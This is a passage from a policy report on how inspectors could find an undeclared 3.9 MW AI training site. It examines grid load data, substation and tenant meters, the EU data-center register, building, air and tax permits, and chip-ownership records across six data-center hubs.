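All six hubs are growing, and legitimate data centers produce the same kind of step in load as the test site. CBRE reports that Northern Virginia's colocation capacity rose by 1,135.9 MW in the year to the first quarter of 2026, an average of 3.1 MW a day. The test site's 3 MW of IT power equals about one day's growth.

CBRE gives the growth in Frankfurt and Singapore as percentages. Frankfurt's 23.0 percent rise to 1,222.5 MW implies an increase of about 229 MW, and Singapore's 11.2 percent rise to 821 MW implies about 83 MW. The Phoenix figure covers only half a year. CBRE's *Silicon Valley Data Centers Expands Modestly as Power‑Rich States Capture Mega‑Campus Growth* (2026) puts Phoenix at 807.3 MW in the second half of 2025, compared with 1,069 MW in the second quarter of 2026.

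| Hub | Added capacity (MW) | Period | Growth per day (MW) | Days to add 3 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | 1,136 | 1 year | 3.1 | 1 |
| Phoenix | 262 | 6 months | 1.4 | 2 |
| Dallas | 380 | 1 year | 1.0 | 3 |
| Frankfurt | 229 | 1 year | 0.63 | 5 |
| Singapore | 83 | 1 year | 0.23 | 13 |
| Amsterdam | 64 | 1 year | 0.18 | 17 |

The Dominion zone's peaks suggest that its load grew about as fast as capacity. EIA reports that the winter peak rose by 45 percent in six years. That is an average of 3.6 MW a day, or roughly one test site. The summer peak rose more slowly, by about one test site every two days. Both estimates are rough, because peaks also depend on the weather, and electric vehicles and electric heating account for part of the growth.

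Steady growth would be easy to subtract, but new data centers add load in steps. Suppose all new capacity comes in 9 MW halls, the size planned at the Frankfurt data center FRA5, and each hall starts at full load on a date the inspector does not know. Singapore would gain about nine such halls a year. A longer comparison averages out more of the daily variation but also includes more of these steps, so beyond a certain length, extra days make the test worse. If σ is 20 MW in Singapore, the best comparison uses about 24 days on each side, and z reaches only about 0.5. In Northern Virginia, z reaches about 0.25, even with the same unrealistically low σ.

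Real halls fill more gradually, so their load rises in slopes that start at unknown dates rather than in sudden steps. An inspector who knew every legitimate tenant's load could subtract this growth completely from the regional total, but would then be relying on individual customers' meters, and the total would add little.

Even the companies that supply these customers have trouble predicting their growth. PJM forecast that data centers in the Dominion zone would draw 4,970 MW at the July 2025 peak. Its *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (PJM, 2026) gives the actual figure as 5,563 MW. The difference of 593 MW equals 152 test sites. PJM has also lowered its estimate of growth in the zone's summer peak over the next ten years, from 6.3 to 5.4 percent a year. Applied to the zone's 2025 peak, that revision amounts to about 215 MW in the first year, or 55 test sites. The inspector therefore has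 to add the large error in "known growth" to the residual.

### A series for data centers alone

An inspector with legal powers could ask for the historical hourly data-center sales that Dominion Energy gives PJM. These data would be more useful than the zone's total load because they exclude homes and shops, which removes much of the effect of the weather. The test site would be 0.07 percent of the zone's data-center load in July 2025, more than four times its share of the whole zone's summer peak.

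The remaining variation comes mostly from a small number of very large customers. Blackwell (2026), the director of Dominion Energy's data-center practice, wrote to PJM that the company models its seven largest or fastest-growing data-center customers individually and about 45 others as a group. Together they drew 4 GW at the 2025 peak, an average of about 77 MW each. PJM's 5,563 MW also includes the customers of electric cooperatives in the zone. A 5 percent increase in one average customer's electricity use would raise the total by as much as the test site would.

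Itron had the same problem with industrial customers in the Delmarva zone. Sales rose and fell sharply from month to month for reasons unrelated to the weather, and Itron could not fit a reasonable model to them. It says that a few large customers often dominate industrial sales, and that corrections to their bills can also cause large changes.

The data-center series also includes only the customers the utility classifies as data centers. PJM subtracts their load from the Dominion zone's history before it relates the remainder to the weather. If the test site is a rented hall in a known data center, its load is in the data-center series. If the utility thinks the building is an ordinary warehouse, its load is in the remainder. An inspector who does not know which kind of building to look for therefore has to test both series.

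Outsiders would have much less data. For data centers, PJM's accuracy report gives monthly peaks and monthly averages of the daily peaks. PJM withholds figures that would reveal a single large customer's load, as it does for the Baltimore zone. A foreign inspector would need help from the utility or the host government to run a daily test.

### The effect of uncertain utilization

An inspector could compare load levels instead of looking for a step. This means estimating how much of the declared capacity is in use, adding cooling and electrical losses, and comparing the total with the load that the utility delivered to the area. Any excess could come from an undeclared site. This method does not require a start date, but it does require an accurate ratio of load to capacity.

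Based on CBRE's colocation figures, an error of one percentage point in that ratio equals about 42 MW of IT power in Northern Virginia, 12 MW in Dallas and Frankfurt, 11 MW in Phoenix, 8 MW in Singapore and 6 MW in Amsterdam. Even the smallest of these errors, in Amsterdam, is twice the test site's IT power.

The available figures are uncertain by far more than one percentage point. Blackwell reports that Dominion Energy's service contracts with connected data centers totaled 9.8 GW in July 2025, so the 4 GW peak was about 41 percent of what customers were entitled to draw. Dividing PJM's figure of 5,563 MW by Knight Frank's 2025 capacity total, plus 30 percent for cooling and losses, gives 79 percent. That is probably too high, because the Dominion zone includes data centers outside Northern Virginia. Still, the two ratios differ by 38 points, mainly because one divides by contracted power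 and the other by the capacity of buildings counted by a property firm.

An inspector could measure the ratio by reading the meter at every declared site. This would remove the uncertainty for declared sites, but the comparison would still require an equally accurate estimate of the electricity used by the homes, offices and factories included in the regional total.

### Matching a step to a building

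None of the six regional totals could reveal the test site. Singapore comes closest because its load series covers only the hub, its weather changes little over the year and its data centers are growing slowly. An inspector there would still need to explain the daily load to within about 0.25 percent and know when every legitimate hall started. Even then, the test would take about 470 days on each side, five times as long as the 90-day training run.

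Even if an inspector could see every rise of 3.9 MW, the regional total would not show where it came from, and many ordinary changes look the same. A refrigerated warehouse, a charging depot for electric buses or a bank's new servers could each add a few megawatts and keep drawing them. Colocation capacity alone grows by the equivalent of 379 test sites a year in Northern Virginia and 21 in Amsterdam, the slowest-growing hub. The inspector would have to use the utility's connection and meter records to match each rise to a customer.

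Some sites would not raise the regional total. If the test site took over a hall from a tenant that had used the same amount of power, the total would return to its old level. EIA notes that its hourly monitor captures only generators that grid operators manage or can see, so a building with its own power supply may be partly or wholly missing from the data. An inspector who finds no rise in the regional total therefore learns almost nothing about whether the site exists.

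## Searching substation and building meters

The regional total adds up thousands of smaller measurements. An inspector who can read them separately no longer has to find the test site's 3.9 MW among several thousand megawatts, because measurements taken closer to the building include less of the surrounding load. Who holds the records also changes closer to the building, from the grid operator to the utility and then to the landlord, and an inspector needs a different legal power to get records from each.

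### From the transmission grid to the submeter

High-voltage transmission lines, many of them 230 kilovolts (kV) in Northern Virginia, bring electricity into a hub. Transformers at a substation lower the voltage, and lines called distribution feeders carry the power to individual buildings. The utility bills each customer from a meter at the building. Landlords who rent space to several tenants often install submeters to divide the bill. The largest data centers have their own substations and need no shared feeder.

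Dominion Energy's slides *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, published with Wharton (2026), give the maximum load of two data-center "pockets" in Northern Virginia. The substation, building and feeder in the table are examples.

| Level | Load (MW) | Test site's share | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion zone | 25,413 | 0.015% | PJM and the utilities |
| Loudoun County pocket | 4,248 | 0.09% | Dominion Energy |
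| Prince William County pocket | 2,186 | 0.18% | Dominion Energy |
| Substation | 200 | 2% | Utility |
| Large colocation building | 60 | 6.5% | Utility and landlord |
| Distribution feeder | 10 | 39% | Utility |
| Test site's own utility meter | 3.9 | 100% | Utility and customer |

The step test that needed decades of data for the Dominion zone becomes practical at these lower levels. If the daily load of a 60 MW building has a standard deviation of 3 MW, the test needs about 11 days of data on each side of the start date. On a feeder with a standard deviation of 1 MW, it needs two days on each side. Utilities sometimes move customers from one feeder to another during repairs, which produces a similar step. An inspector can recognize the transfer because the load on a neighboring feeder falls by the same amount.

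Different companies hold the customer data in different hubs. In Northern Virginia, it is Dominion Energy or an electric cooperative, and in Phoenix, it is one of two utilities. Dallas customers buy electricity from competing retailers, but the network company Oncor owns the meters. In Singapore, SP Group runs the network and reads the meters. In Frankfurt and Amsterdam, a large customer can hire a separate metering company, so an inspector may have to ask several firms to get a complete list of customers.

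### A building with its own meter

If the test site has a building to itself, the utility already has the records the inspector wants, which give the customer's name, the address and the electricity used, usually for every hour or quarter of an hour. Over a 90-day training run, the meter would record about 8,400 megawatt-hours. The utility would also have had to provide a connection large enough for the load, so its engineers probably discussed the site with the customer before it opened.

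An inspector without an address could ask for a list of every customer whose load averages more than 1 MW and changes little between day and night, then remove the declared sites. Adding up the accounts at each address first would catch a building whose load is split across more than one meter. The Dominion zone's average load of roughly 16,000 MW could supply at most about 4,100 customers as large as the test site, and Singapore's peak load could supply about 2,050. The real numbers must be far lower, because homes and small businesses use much of the electricity.

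Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how much such a list would reveal. They looked for high, continuous load that varies little between day and night, which separates a computing site from most commercial buildings. But other customers have the same pattern, and the paper compares them at three sizes. It takes its counts of data centers from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

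| Continuous load | Data centers worldwide above this size | Other customers with a similar pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1 MW | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges |
| 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations, among millions of mid-size US commercial customers |

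At 10 MW, a utility can easily see the load but cannot tell from its size whether the customer trains AI models. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, and from these alone an inspector would find many legitimate buildings with the same outside signs as an undeclared site. At 0.1 MW, Koopmanschap and Barten find nothing distinctive in the load. They rate power monitoring as partly effective at 10 MW and 1 MW if nobody is trying to hide the site.

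The test site, at 3.9 MW, falls between those two sizes. The paper doesn't directly count data centers above 1 MW, so its range there is bounded only by its counts for larger and smaller sites. The lower end of that range should be 335, because there could be as few as 335 data centers above 10 MW. A smooth curve through the middle of the ranges at 10 MW and 0.1 MW suggests that roughly 1,300 data centers worldwide are at least as large as the test site. This estimate relies on old data, and Koopmanschap and Barten say the count above 10 MW is probably too low.

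The task would be easier for an inspector with one utility's records than these worldwide counts suggest. A local list comes with names and addresses, and most look-alikes are easy to explain, such as a hospital with patients or a cold store with refrigerated trucks. The inspector can visit the buildings that have no obvious reason to use 3.9 MW all night. Flat load is therefore a good way to choose which buildings to check, although it cannot prove what a building does.

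These searches depend on the utility's cooperation, because outsiders can't see individual customers' readings. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a serious limit when a government is hiding the site. They also note that a site with its own generators can stay off the utility's records.

### What searches for illegal mining can teach

Utilities already search meter data for computers that nobody reported. The best-known cases are in Malaysia, where people have stolen electricity to mine cryptocurrency by running computers day and night. The country's energy ministry said in late 2025 that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had found about 13,800 premises where this was happening since 2020, and that the losses came to about 4.6 billion ringgit, or a little over $1 billion.

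That is an average of about 330,000 ringgit per premises. At half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the money would buy about 670 megawatt-hours, which the test site would use in a week. A typical mine that ran for a year before the utility found it would have drawn less than 80 kW, about a fiftieth of the test site's load. So a utility can find computing sites much smaller than a few megawatts when it has a reason to look.

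Missing money prompted the search in Malaysia. A utility can look for electricity theft by measuring the electricity entering a feeder and subtracting what it bills to the customers on that feeder. Wires and transformers normally lose a few percent, so a much larger gap suggests that someone is bypassing a meter. A stolen load of 3.9 MW would leave 39 percent of a 10 MW feeder's electricity unbilled.

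The test site's owner, by contrast, could pay the bill. The feeder's supply would then match the total on the customers' meters, and the utility would have no loss to investigate. It might also welcome a large customer with steady demand. The Malaysian figures therefore show that utilities can locate small computing loads, but not how likely they are to find a site that pays for its electricity. An inspector would have to give the utility another reason to search, such as a legal duty to report large flat loads.

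Comparing a feeder's load with its customers' metered use is still useful for checking records that a government hands over. If officials deleted the test site's account, the remaining customers' use would add up to less than the feeder's load, leaving the same gap as electricity theft. To hide the gap, the officials would also have to change the feeder's readings and then the substation's. An inspector who can compare all three sets of records with an independent measurement at the substation has a reasonable test of whether the customer list is complete.

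### A tenant behind the landlord's meter

The utility's list is much less useful if the test site rents a hall in a colocation building, because the utility's customer is then the landlord, whose meter measures the whole building. An inspector looking at that meter would see the load of a known data center, perhaps 60 MW. The load might rise by 3.9 MW when the tenant starts, but landlords routinely fill empty halls.

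Only the landlord can tell how much power each tenant uses. A lease for a large hall usually sets the power the tenant may use, and a submeter records the actual use. The submeter on the tenant's equipment would show only the 3 MW of IT power. It is unusual for a hall to run near its contracted limit for weeks, so one that does deserves a closer look.

An inspector can test whether a landlord has left a tenant out. At the test case's ratio of 1.3 between total power and computing load, a building that draws 60 MW has about 46.2 MW of computing load. If the landlord reported every submeter except the test site's, the total would be 43.2 MW and the ratio would appear to be 1.39. An inspector who knew the true ratio to within a few hundredths would notice. Cooling needs change with the weather, so the comparison should use readings from the same days, preferably over a whole year.

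Inspectors cannot tell from a submeter what the computers are doing. Chips that answer users' questions around the clock may draw power about as steadily as chips that train a model. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would struggle to tell one use of AI chips from another by power consumption alone if a determined government were trying to mislead them. They think it might be feasible if inspectors also had temporary access to the code. For the test site, the submeter can show that a tenant uses 3 MW, and the inspector then needs the tenant's name, an explanation of the power use and probably a visit.

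The smaller hubs have few enough landlords that an inspector could ask each one for a list of tenants using more than 1 MW. The lists would cover every rented hall that landlords report honestly. Singapore's 70 or so data centers could hold at most about 470 tenants of the test site's size, compared with nearly 1,400 in Northern Virginia's colocation space.

### The powers an inspector would need

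A law that gives inspectors access to a utility's records may not cover a landlord's. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal barriers out of their analysis, but what an inspector can find depends largely on whose records the law covers.

| Record | Who holds it | Power a domestic inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Substation and feeder loads | Utility or grid operator | Power to demand operating records from utilities |
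| Customer names, addresses and hourly readings | Utility or metering company | The same power, with an exception to customer confidentiality |
| Submeter readings, leases and tenants' names | Landlord | Power to demand business records from landlords |
| The equipment in the hall | Landlord and tenant | Their consent, or a right of entry such as a warrant |

In the United States, a regulator would typically demand records with a subpoena, which its governing law must allow. State utility commissions already oversee the companies that hold the meter data, but mainly to set rates and protect service, so an AI regulator would need either its own powers or a formal arrangement with each commission. The law should cover both requests about a single suspicious address and broader requests for data on all large customers.

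A foreign inspector would need the host government to collect the records under its own law and hand them over, or to require utilities and landlords to answer the inspector directly. The treaty would also need to cover substation readings, because without them the inspector could not check whether the customer list was complete.

### What the 2024 disturbance revealed

Grid engineers in Northern Virginia have traced a large change in load to individual data centers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid, describes the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. On July 10, 2024, a device that protects a 230 kV line from lightning failed. Automatic switches repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. Each time, the voltage in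 the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for less than a tenth of a second.

About 1,500 MW of data-center load dropped off the grid because the data centers' own equipment, not the utility, switched them to batteries and backup generators. Many sites had controls that counted the voltage dips and disconnected the site after three within a minute, and someone then had to reconnect it by hand. About 1,260 MW dropped off at the third dip and stayed off for hours.

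Bauer (2025) reported for NERC in *Data Center Event* that the loss came from about 60 load points at 25 to 30 substations. The individual losses ranged from 2 to 85 MW, so the smallest was about half the test site's load. This is good evidence that engineers can isolate a few megawatts with existing instruments when they look below the regional total.

The engineers' study of the sudden load loss is weaker evidence that they could find an unknown site, because they knew when the loss had happened and were looking in an area full of known data centers. A load point may also serve a whole building, so its readings would not separate the tenants. NERC had to talk to data-center owners to learn why the load had dropped, because grid-side measurements did not show how the equipment inside had behaved.

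Such disturbances could still give an inspector an occasional clue. NERC says centralized battery backup units are usually 2 to 5 MW, so one unit could power the test site's computers. If a supposed warehouse's grid demand fell by 3.9 MW at the third dip and stayed down for hours, it would have behaved like the data centers around it. A hospital with backup power might do the same. A computing site with different controls might stay connected, so the absence of a drop would not rule out computing in a building.

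A larger event on July 22, 2026, again showed the limits of regional totals. Wharton put the load that moved to backup power at about 3,800 MW, the most PJM had ever experienced. PJM's total fell by 3,779 MW and the Dominion zone's by 3,869 MW, while the two losses in Dominion Energy's timeline add up to 4,069 MW. The measurements cover slightly different moments, but the highest and lowest differ by 290 MW, as much as 74 test sites would draw. Dominion Energy's engineers could still tell that one data center had fed current back into the faulty line.

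### What NERC has asked for since

After the 2024 event, NERC asked grid companies to watch for load losses that coincide with faults and to require large customers to supply models of how their equipment responds, though it had not yet decided what counted as a large load. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC later evaluated 33,282 MW of operating data-center load and found that modeling tools could not predict how 77 percent of it would behave in a disturbance. The grid companies knew these loads existed but did not know enough about the equipment behind the meter.

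NERC asked for much more detail in May 2026, in NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). Several of the requests would help an inspector:

- Grid planners should collect information on what each facility does, including the percentage of its activity devoted to AI training.
- They should record how much of the load goes to computers and how much to cooling and other equipment. This would give an inspector an independent figure for checking a landlord's submeters.
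- Converting a facility to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training, should trigger a new review.
- Transmission owners should install recorders that measure continuously and capture more detail during a disturbance.

Grid companies had to report on their progress, but the actions were voluntary. NERC planned to give federal regulators only an anonymized summary of the responses. An inspector who wanted details about one building would have to get them from the companies that collected them.

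The size threshold matters more for the test site. NERC's draft registration rules of April 2026 would have covered computing loads at connections of at least 20 MW and 60 kV. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026), a law firm's summary, the draft included both end users and the companies that host them if they had at least 1 MW of computing load. It therefore seems to have covered a 3 MW tenant in a 60 MW building.

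The revised draft would probably leave that tenant out. In August, NERC (2026) proposed to register the owners and operators of computing sites instead, and Wharton gives the new minimum as 50 MW at 100 kV or above. The landlord of a 60 MW building connected at that voltage would have to register, but the size rule would not require a separate entry for each tenant. A stand-alone test site would be below both the original and revised thresholds, at about a thirteenth of the revised minimum.

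These proposals are on their way to becoming binding. On July 16, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees NERC, ordered it to file standards and registration criteria by the end of 2026 (FERC, 2026). POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* explains that regulators had until then treated computing loads mainly as ordinary customers. In October, the proposed standards still used the 50 MW minimum and needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the commission in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

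PJM's filing would add its own registry, also for loads of 50 MW or more at one location, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. Grid operators chose this size because suddenly losing a large site can disturb the grid, while losing a few megawatts cannot. An inspector could use the new records to learn about a large building that might contain the test site. The inspector would still need the landlord's submeters to find the tenant, or the utility's ordinary billing records to find a separate 3.9 MW building.

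## Checking registers, permits and chip records

Meter records can give an inspector a list of buildings with large, steady loads. To find out which are undeclared, the inspector has to compare that list with other records. Energy regulators, permit offices and tax collectors keep files on buildings or equipment, and chip sellers know who their customers are. None of them collects this information to enforce a limit on AI training. That can be an advantage, because an owner who hides chips from an AI regulator may still obey energy law.

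### What the European register covers

Frankfurt and Amsterdam are subject to EU law. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires the operator of any data center with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report to a European database every year. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 lowers the threshold to 300 kW. The test site's 3 MW is six times the EU threshold and ten times the German one, so its operator would have to report it in either hub if it had its own building.

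Both thresholds are well above the roughly 21 kW needed to run 16 H100s, the draft treaty's limit. At 1.3 kW per chip, a cluster of about 380 H100s could stay below the EU threshold.

Each report lists the owner, operator, municipality, opening date, floor area and installed IT power, along with the energy use of the whole site and of the computers alone. Computer rooms in a building with another main purpose, such as an office block, must also be reported, so converting part of an existing building does not avoid the requirement. For at least ten years, operators must keep a record of where they took their measurements, which would help an inspector who later doubted the figures.

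If the test site rents a hall, its landlord reports instead. The regulation treats whoever manages the entire data center as the operator, and a company with its own servers in rented space as a colocation customer. The landlord includes the customer's 3 MW in its total. In the 60 MW building used earlier, 3 MW is 6.5 percent of the computing load of about 46 MW. Landlords report a weighted average when installed power changes during the year, so equipment that stayed for only 90 days would add 1.6 percent.

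The landlord's reporting files may not identify the tenant either, because the regulation allows landlords to collect customers' figures through an anonymous internal system. Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data-center operators, wrote that requiring landlords to collect data on tenants' equipment and traffic "has proved to be unworkable". It also recommended that operators report the capacity of servers with graphics processors, such as the H100, separately from that of ordinary servers. An inspector could then see which buildings contain such chips, but not who owns them.

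### Who can see the reports

The Commission can see every individual report, and each member state can see those from its own territory. Both must keep the reports confidential, and the database publishes only national and EU totals. A separate EU directive requires operators to publish much of the same information themselves, but exempts trade secrets. An AI inspector would therefore need a legal way to access the national energy authority's files.

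The public will see more if a new rating scheme takes effect. The Commission announced it on September 21, 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). The database would issue each reporting data center a public label grading its energy and water efficiency, with the first labels due by August 15, 2027. The labels will not give a site's total electricity use, as the Greek technology outlet InfoCom explains in *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026). But operators will have to provide their label to anyone who asks, so an operator of a 3 MW data center who cannot produce one has probably not reported.

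Sites used only for defense or civil protection do not have to report. This is a serious gap for a foreign inspector, since a government that wanted to hide a site could classify it as military. The treaty's own declarations would have to include those sites.

The register is also slow, because operators report by May 15 on the previous calendar year. If the test site began a 90-day run on January 1, 2026, the run would end on March 31, and the first report covering it would be due more than 13 months later. The register is therefore more useful for locating chips that stay in one place than for interrupting a training run.

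### How many operators comply

The consultancy EY and the Borderstep Institute checked the first round of reports for the Commission in *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability* (EY and Borderstep, 2025). By June 2025, 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centers in the EU (35 percent) had reported. The share was higher in Germany, at 335 of 456 (73 percent), and in the Netherlands, at 85 of 192 (44 percent). Six member states had no usable reports.

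These rates may understate compliance because the estimated totals include data centers too small to have to report. Of the 770 that reported, 608 were above 500 kW. If only half of the estimated 2,199 were above that size, the compliance rate among them would be about 55 percent. No government could supply a complete count of its data centers, so EY and Borderstep estimated the totals from a voluntary directory, trade associations and other sources. However, the directory misses some data centers, which would push the true rate down.

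A second round of reporting in the Netherlands had similar problems. Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025), on the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, found reports for 104 Dutch data centers, 24 more than a year earlier. Three other counts put the country's total at 184, 194 and 289, so the reporting rate was between 36 and 57 percent. About a quarter of the reporting facilities, with almost half of the floor space, left out their energy use. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) described unresolved problems with confidentiality and data quality across the EU, but found that the Netherlands published its data more openly than any other member state.

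Despite these gaps, the register would be useful for a site of this size, because only 75 German and 18 Dutch data centers reported an installed power between 2 and 10 MW. An AI inspector with access to the reports could compare all 93 with the list of declared chip clusters in a few days, and ask each unlisted operator what equipment it has. That would catch an owner who reported to the energy authority but not to the AI regulator. Some data centers, especially in the Netherlands, filed reports without giving their installed power, so the inspector would have to include those too.

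The figures in a report can also help rank the candidates. German data centers reported an average of 2,931 kW of installed IT power and about 10.5 million kilowatt-hours of IT energy a year. That energy equals a constant load of 1,197 kW, or about 41 percent of installed power. The test site would be near 100 percent if it trained models all year. If it trained for only 90 days, its annual average would be about 25 percent, so a low figure would not rule out training.

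### Reporting rules in the other hubs

Singapore controls data centers mainly by deciding who may build them, which it does through competitive calls for new capacity. The latest provisional award averages 50 MW per operator. A new 3 MW data center would probably need official approval, but it is unclear how officials would treat servers in a building with another use. A tenant who rents an existing hall adds no capacity and presumably needs no allocation. Officials count more than 70 facilities, which implies that a ministry has a list an inspector could request.

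The American rules cover large new grid connections, apparently starting at 25 MW in Virginia and 75 MW in Texas. An inspector should confirm both figures with the state regulators, but Virginia's threshold would have to be 84 percent lower to include a 3.9 MW site, and Texas's 95 percent lower. A landlord with a 60 MW building would be above Virginia's threshold but below Texas's. Arizona has no confirmed statewide threshold, so an inspector in Phoenix would have to start with the two utilities and the city's planning office.

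| Hub | Rule | Test site in its own building | Test site as a tenant | Who can see an individual entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Energy reporting from 300 kW (EU: 500 kW) | Must report | Landlord reports the building's total | German authorities and the Commission; public labels planned for 2027 |
| Amsterdam | Energy reporting from 500 kW | Must report | Landlord reports the building's total | Dutch authorities and the Commission; the Netherlands also publishes data |
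| Singapore | Government allocation of new capacity | Probably needs approval | Probably no new approval | Government |
| Northern Virginia | Large-load rules, apparently from 25 MW | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Utility and state regulator |
| Dallas | Large-load rules, apparently from 75 MW | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Utility and state regulator |
| Phoenix | No confirmed statewide threshold | Unclear | Unclear | Utilities and local officials |

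No hub has a confirmed rule requiring the test site, as a tenant, to report in its own name. The rules apply to whoever runs the building or connects it to the grid, which here is the landlord.

EIA's 2026 pilot survey of data centers could lead to a federal record of them. A pilot tests questions on a limited group, so an inspector could infer nothing from a building's absence. A permanent survey would help an inspector only if it covered sites of a few megawatts and the law let the agency share individual answers, which statistical agencies usually promise to keep confidential.

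### Permits, connection requests and taxes

Even if no register covers the site, its owner may have had to apply for permits or power. Construction usually requires building and electrical permits, and a new 3.9 MW supply requires a request to the utility. Diesel backup generators may need an air-quality permit. Some local governments also tax business equipment, including computers.

| Record | What puts the test site in it | Own building | Rented hall |
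|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-connection request | A new or larger electricity supply | Yes, unless the supply is already large enough | No, the landlord already has the connection |
| Building or electrical permit | New construction, wiring or cooling | Usually | Only if the hall needs major work |
| Air-quality permit | Generators above the local size limit | If it has such generators | Usually only the landlord's permit |
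| Equipment tax return | Owning taxable computers | Where such a tax exists | Yes, often in the tenant's own name |

The air permit is the most informative of these records for an ordinary data center. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for researching large AI sites, data centers normally need an air permit, which lists the number of backup generators and the capacity of each. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak load. For the test site, that could mean two 2 MW generators and a spare. The application may also include the address, the owner's name and blueprints. But hospitals and factories also have generators of this size, and some computing sites have little backup power. The size at which a generator needs a permit also varies by location, so an inspector has to know the local limit before concluding anything from a missing permit.

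The construction cost listed on a building permit may reveal the site. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of IT power costs $12 billion for the building, land and utility connections, and another $26 billion for computing equipment. At those rates the test site would need about $36 million of construction and $78 million of equipment, which is close to the $72 million estimated earlier from the price of H100s. Small sites may cost more or less per megawatt, and a converted building should cost less than a new one. Even so, a permit for many millions of dollars of electrical and cooling work in a plain warehouse would give an inspector good reason to ask questions.

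Water permits are less likely to help, because a site this small would probably have no permit that lists a cooling flow. Koopmanschap and Barten note that cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Smaller sites usually have air-cooled equipment. If the test site did have such a permit, its 3.9 MW would correspond to a flow of about 2,700 gallons a minute. This uses Epoch AI's conversion for a Google data center in Omaha, where a permit's cooling flow of 144,480 gallons a minute implied about 212 MW of heat.

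Equipment tax records have a major advantage over the other records because the owner of the computers often has to file them. If a county taxed half of the purchase price at 4 percent, for example, a tenant with $72 million of chips would owe about $1.4 million in the first year. The county's tax office would know about that tenant even if the landlord's declaration omitted it. Tax offices usually have to keep returns confidential, so the inspector's legal powers would have to cover them explicitly. The records will also omit owners who do not file, and some hubs may have no such tax.

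### A count that uses permits

Epoch AI has compiled one of the most detailed public lists of AI data centers, and permits are one of its three main sources. Its researchers first learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, other databases, social media or satellite images. They then search online permit databases for documents on the site and compare these with images and company statements. Permits therefore mostly add detail about sites already known to the researchers, although a permit can also give the exact address when a news report names only the county.

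The researchers had six estimates of power capacity for the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and they settled on 147 MW. The 51 MW spread is as large as the load of 13 test sites, so even a carefully checked estimate for a large building could not reveal a tenant the size of one test site.

Epoch AI estimates that the list covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that many data centers under 100 MW are missing, and the test site would draw only about 4 MW. Many local governments do not put permits online. Even when the researchers know a building well, they often cannot tell who uses it, because companies keep their rental agreements secret.

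Permits may still be useful for finding a small site. The researchers want to measure the world's AI capacity, and a 3 MW site adds too little to that total to justify much searching. But an inspector assigned to one county could read every electrical permit issued there in the past three years, including those that are only on paper. It is unknown how many small sites such a search would find. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities also leave fewer traces, since they employ fewer people and attract less attention.

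### Tracing the chips

Another approach is to trace the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The table converts the totals into test sites with 2,300 chips each, ignoring differences in speed between chip types.

| Group of chips | Chips | Equivalent number of test sites |
|---|---|---|
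| Worldwide total | 20.2 million | 8,800 |
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million | 6,800 |
| Attributed to China, without a named company | 1.12 million | 490 |
| Other owners, small or unknown | 3.36 million | 1,500 |

The 4.5 million chips in the last two rows would fill about 2,000 test sites. Many of these chips belong to smaller companies that an investigator could probably identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough for about 430 test sites. Most of the unidentified owners may never have published how many chips they bought, so the gap does not show that hundreds of undeclared sites exist.

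An inspector who knows who owns the chips may still not know where they are. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that hold about 15 percent of the total, or 3 million chips. Some 12.7 million more had a known owner but no building in the data, nearly three times the number without a known owner. The newer figure of 46 percent measures computing capacity rather than the number of chips, so it is not directly comparable with the 15 percent. A company with a million chips could have 2,300 of them in a rented hall in Frankfurt without any change to its entry in the ownership data.

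These totals are also estimates, and Epoch AI's researchers did not count individual chips. A 0.1 percent error in the 15.7 million total would be 15,700 chips, enough for about seven test sites. So subtracting known chips from the total fails for the same reason as subtracting declared capacity from a property survey.

Sellers' records would be much more useful. If the test site has H100s in the usual eight-chip servers, its owner had to acquire about 288 servers, and somebody shipped them to an address. An inspector who can demand invoices and serial numbers from manufacturers and distributors could list every delivery of more than 16 chips and compare the addresses with the declared facilities. These records won't show where the servers ended up if the first buyer resells them or smuggles them abroad, though repairs and warranty claims might later reveal where some of them went.

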